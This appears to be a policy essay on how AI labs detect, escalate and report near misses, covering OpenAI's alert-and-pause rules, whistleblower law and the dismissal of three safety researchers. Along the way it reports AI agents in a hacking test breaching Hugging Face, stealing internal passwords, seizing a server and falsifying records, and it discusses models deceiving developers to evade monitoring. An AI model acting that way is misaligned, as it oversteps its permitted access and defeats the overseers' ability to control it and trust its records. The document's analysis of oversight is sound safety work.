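Outsiders mostly cannot run these searches. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their logs, and both replied without releasing them, according to his office. The companies have some good reasons to refuse, since the logs may contain passwords and working attack methods. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Other researchers can use it to check Anthropic's analysis of that case, but not its claim that there were only four incidents.

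### What only people can report

Many near misses never appear in a model's transcript, because they happen before a test begins or in a conversation between colleagues.

| What happened | What the records might contain | What a person could add |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer skipped the connection check | A ticked box, or nothing | That nobody ran the check, and why |
| An engineer corrected a dangerous setting before the test | One changed line in a file | That the old setting would have opened the internet |
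| A responder ignored an alert | The time and the responder's name | That the previous 20 alerts had been false |
| A manager pressed a team to finish by Friday | Perhaps a calendar entry | What the team left out to meet the deadline |
| A researcher doubted a reassuring result | The result | The doubt, and what would settle it |

An engineer might give a model a live password and cancel it an hour later. A search of the test files could find the password if someone thought to look for it, but it would not show that the live and dummy passwords had similar names.

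A lab could search its employees' messages for mentions of near misses, but staff who expect this will soon move their frank conversations elsewhere.

Detection was only part of the problem at OpenAI, because staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody put those sightings together and told the people deciding whether to restart the tests. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring were also making a judgement about the future, which a search of past transcripts could not have provided.

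AI labs depend less on staff than hospitals do to learn what happened in a test, but just as much to learn why it happened and what nearly happened. Whoever sets up a log search also has to know what to look for, and a report from a worried engineer may be the best way to find out.

### OpenAI's escalation rules

Before the breach, OpenAI used its software for monitoring models' reasoning mainly on internal coding work, and less on research tests such as ExploitGym. This explains where the gap was, though not why the company accepted it. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to monitor every task in which a model can use tools, and described what should happen after an alert:

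1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any time of day or night. Those staff can end the experiment.
3. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
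4. If nobody responds within a short time, software will end the test automatically. OpenAI was still building this part.

A rule like this could have made a large difference on July 19, when responders took more than five hours after an alert at 12:03 UTC to begin stopping the test. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole a large batch of internal passwords and keys at 14:43 and took control of an important server at 15:59. A pause at 12:33 would have come before both. But the alert was about unusual account activity, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have classed it as severe.

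OpenAI also planned a wider protocol for misaligned behaviour, which would assign each type of behaviour a severity level and each level a set response. The triggers would include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and breaches of another company's security. The protocol would specify who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It would also cover problems that employees notice themselves.

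OpenAI may still respond more slowly to employees' observations than to a monitor's alerts. It described the 30-minute limit as part of its monitoring system, but promised only that employees' reports would be assessed and escalated "appropriately". A team of people made the late-May sighting, so the limit might not apply if the same thing happened again. OpenAI could fix this by letting any employee raise a severe alert, subject to the same 30-minute limit.

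### Whether a pause rule lifts blame from the responder

A fixed rule protects responders best when an alarm turns out to be false. Stopping a test wastes computing time and may delay a release, so a responder who stops one on a hunch may have to justify the decision to an executive. Under OpenAI's rule, the responder only has to point out that 30 minutes passed without a conclusive answer.

Responders who let a test continue get less protection, because they can no longer argue that nobody told them what to do. This is fair if they have the training and authority to follow the rule.

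The rule also relies on someone to judge which alerts are severe, and on a responder to judge what counts as conclusive. Suppose a lab receives 100 severe alerts a year, of which five are real, and responders can clear 60 of the false ones in time. They will pause 40 tests, 35 of them needlessly. Executives who see the delays from those 35 pauses may press staff to clear alerts faster, and a tired responder with two minutes left may call an ambiguous alert false. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments in a similar situation. A lab could check for this by having someone else re-examine a sample of the cleared alerts.

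If software ends a test because nobody answered an alert, no responder has made a decision. Responsibility then lies mostly with whoever set the alert threshold and arranged the on-call rota, since they had more time to think than a responder would have had.

A pause also has limited value if nobody uses it to investigate. OpenAI's brief pause in early July did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The person who approves a restart should therefore have to read every earlier report about the same test, a requirement that would have been more useful in July than a rule about stopping.

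### Hotlines and internal complaints

Labs also have channels for employees who think the company is doing something wrong. When current and former OpenAI employees called for whistleblower protection in June 2024, the company said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of it.

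Since January 2026, California's advanced AI law, SB 53, has required every large developer to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly updates are a good idea because research on hospitals suggests that people who never hear back stop reporting.

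None of these channels is designed for everyday near misses. An engineer who nearly ran a test with the wrong setting has no one else's wrongdoing to report. An integrity hotline would seem too dramatic, and an anonymous report would make it hard to ask her how the mistake happened. A lab needs a separate, simpler form for such cases. Staff could give their names to a small team that removes the names before passing the report on, as NASA does for pilots.

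Anthropic has said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. OpenAI has published a similar framework. Both should help other labs, but they cover model behaviour. Neither company has promised to publish how often its staff skipped a check or corrected a dangerous setting just in time.

### What the law requires companies to report

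California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. The laws are aimed mainly at serious harm.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or stealing it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
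| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Nearly the same incidents, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |

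SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

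Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face breach meets that definition. Nobody was injured and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, but some agents falsified records, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. The law probably would not cover a less conspicuous failure. The California Attorney General has alleged many losses of control, and SB 53 would not have required a report of any in which nobody was hurt and no model deceived the company.

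The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering the 2026 incidents, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. It still doesn't require companies to report a live password that an engineer cancels in time, or a connection that a colleague closes before a test begins.

Leaving minor near misses out of these laws is defensible. A company that had to report every wrong setting to a regulator would have a reason to define near misses narrowly, and the regulator could not read all the reports. But leaving them out means no authority will learn about most near misses unless labs share them voluntarily. If three labs each have one close call with the same contractor's software, each may treat it as a fluke. Requiring labs to send a regulator anonymous summaries once a year would let the regulator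 notice the pattern without much extra work for anyone.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's on-call responders would probably qualify, but an engineer who builds test environments might not, and an employee of a contractor such as Irregular almost certainly would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

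The law protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate, but not to a journalist or an outside research group such as METR.

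An older, broader California law protects nearly all employees who tell the government or a supervisor about a suspected violation of any law. But many safety problems are not illegal. An engineer who thinks a sandbox is too weak may not be able to identify any law the company has broken.

European law offers more protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. But most people who test models at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, so the directive may help few of them.

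A whistleblower law also does little for someone reporting their own mistake, because it stops a company from punishing the report but usually not the mistake. A lab could waive the penalty for inadvertent mistakes, as the FAA does for pilots. It could write the waiver into its employment contracts without waiting for a new law.

### Whether reports can be used in court

American hospitals have a legal protection that AI labs lack. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to an approved patient safety organisation, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for patterns. People who sue the hospital generally cannot obtain those reports or use them as evidence. The hospital also may not punish an employee for making such a report in good faith. The Act does not protect patients' medical records, so an injured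 patient can still use them to prove what happened.

No equivalent law covers reports of AI incidents. SB 53 exempts the reports that companies file with the state from California's public records law, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. The exemption does not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy.

California's suit against OpenAI shows why written reports of near misses worry companies. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). An internal report in which an engineer had warned about a weak sandbox would help prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The same report might also have prevented the breach if someone had acted on it. A lab's lawyers could reasonably advise staff to discuss such worries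 by phone, which would make it harder for both the state and the lab's own investigators to learn about them.

The complaint also calls OpenAI's statements about the attack "self-serving". It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's own chronology, responders were investigating an internal alert on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day. A court will have to resolve this discrepancy, and will need OpenAI's records to do so.

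A law modelled on the 2005 Act could protect near-miss reports and the analysis of them while keeping logs, instructions and executives' decisions available to the courts. It should not protect any warning sent to a person with the power to act on it, because an executive who ignored the warning could then use the law to hide it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Legal protections may matter less to employees than what happens to colleagues they know. Around the start of October, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

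OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

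According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The company suspected that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, which may have made the company quicker to suspect a leak.

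The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They answered the allegations in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. The letter describes OpenAI's policies for the investigation as still "being developed in real time", and says he tried to follow them as they stood.
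- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he checked with his managers, believed senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. She has said that OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email as the reason for dismissing her.

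The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and they destroyed evidence that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI may have had a clear policy on confidential information, and the researchers may still have been doing what colleagues normally did. Korbak and colleagues worry that OpenAI dismissed them for conduct "considered normal last month". The substitution test applies here, and OpenAI could resolve much of the question by showing an independent reviewer the policy, the date it took effect and how other employees had dealt with outside groups.

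Wang's account is the most relevant to near-miss reporting. If it is accurate, a fault she had already asked IT to fix led her to make an honest mistake, which she reported almost immediately. Any employee who believes that OpenAI dismissed her for this has a strong reason not to report the next misdirected email. OpenAI says it found several violations, so it may have had other reasons, but colleagues who do not know those reasons will judge the dismissal by what they have heard.

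SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their version is correct. The law's protected channels do not include METR or Redwood Research, although OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. Under Anthropic's clearer agreement with METR, employees who share confidential information with the investigators should not have to guess whether the company will object. The agreement would be even more useful if Anthropic named the topics that remain off limits.

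On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of November 13. Constantin reported that the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, on August 31, had not mentioned the employees who warned executives about monitoring.

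### Measuring the effect on other staff

The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and discussed their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers know many of those colleagues well, but they had already left the company and had an interest in showing that it had treated them badly. No published survey or count of internal reports shows whether OpenAI's staff now speak up less.

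According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition called Pacing the Frontier, which is some evidence of how openly they spoke before. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that might suggest fear, but it could also mean that fewer agreed with it.

An outside organisation could get a better answer with a short anonymous survey that asks staff what they would do in a few situations, such as opening the wrong email, noticing unexpected internet access or disagreeing with a manager about a test. The EU's code of practice already lists anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy safety culture. OpenAI has no published baseline from before October, so the surveyors would need to compare teams that worked closely with the three researchers with teams that did not. A large gap would be a warning, even though those teams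 may always have differed.

OpenAI could also audit its logs from before and after October to see whether employees had begun to report a smaller share of problems. Staff would have to believe the company was not using the audit to find out who had kept quiet.
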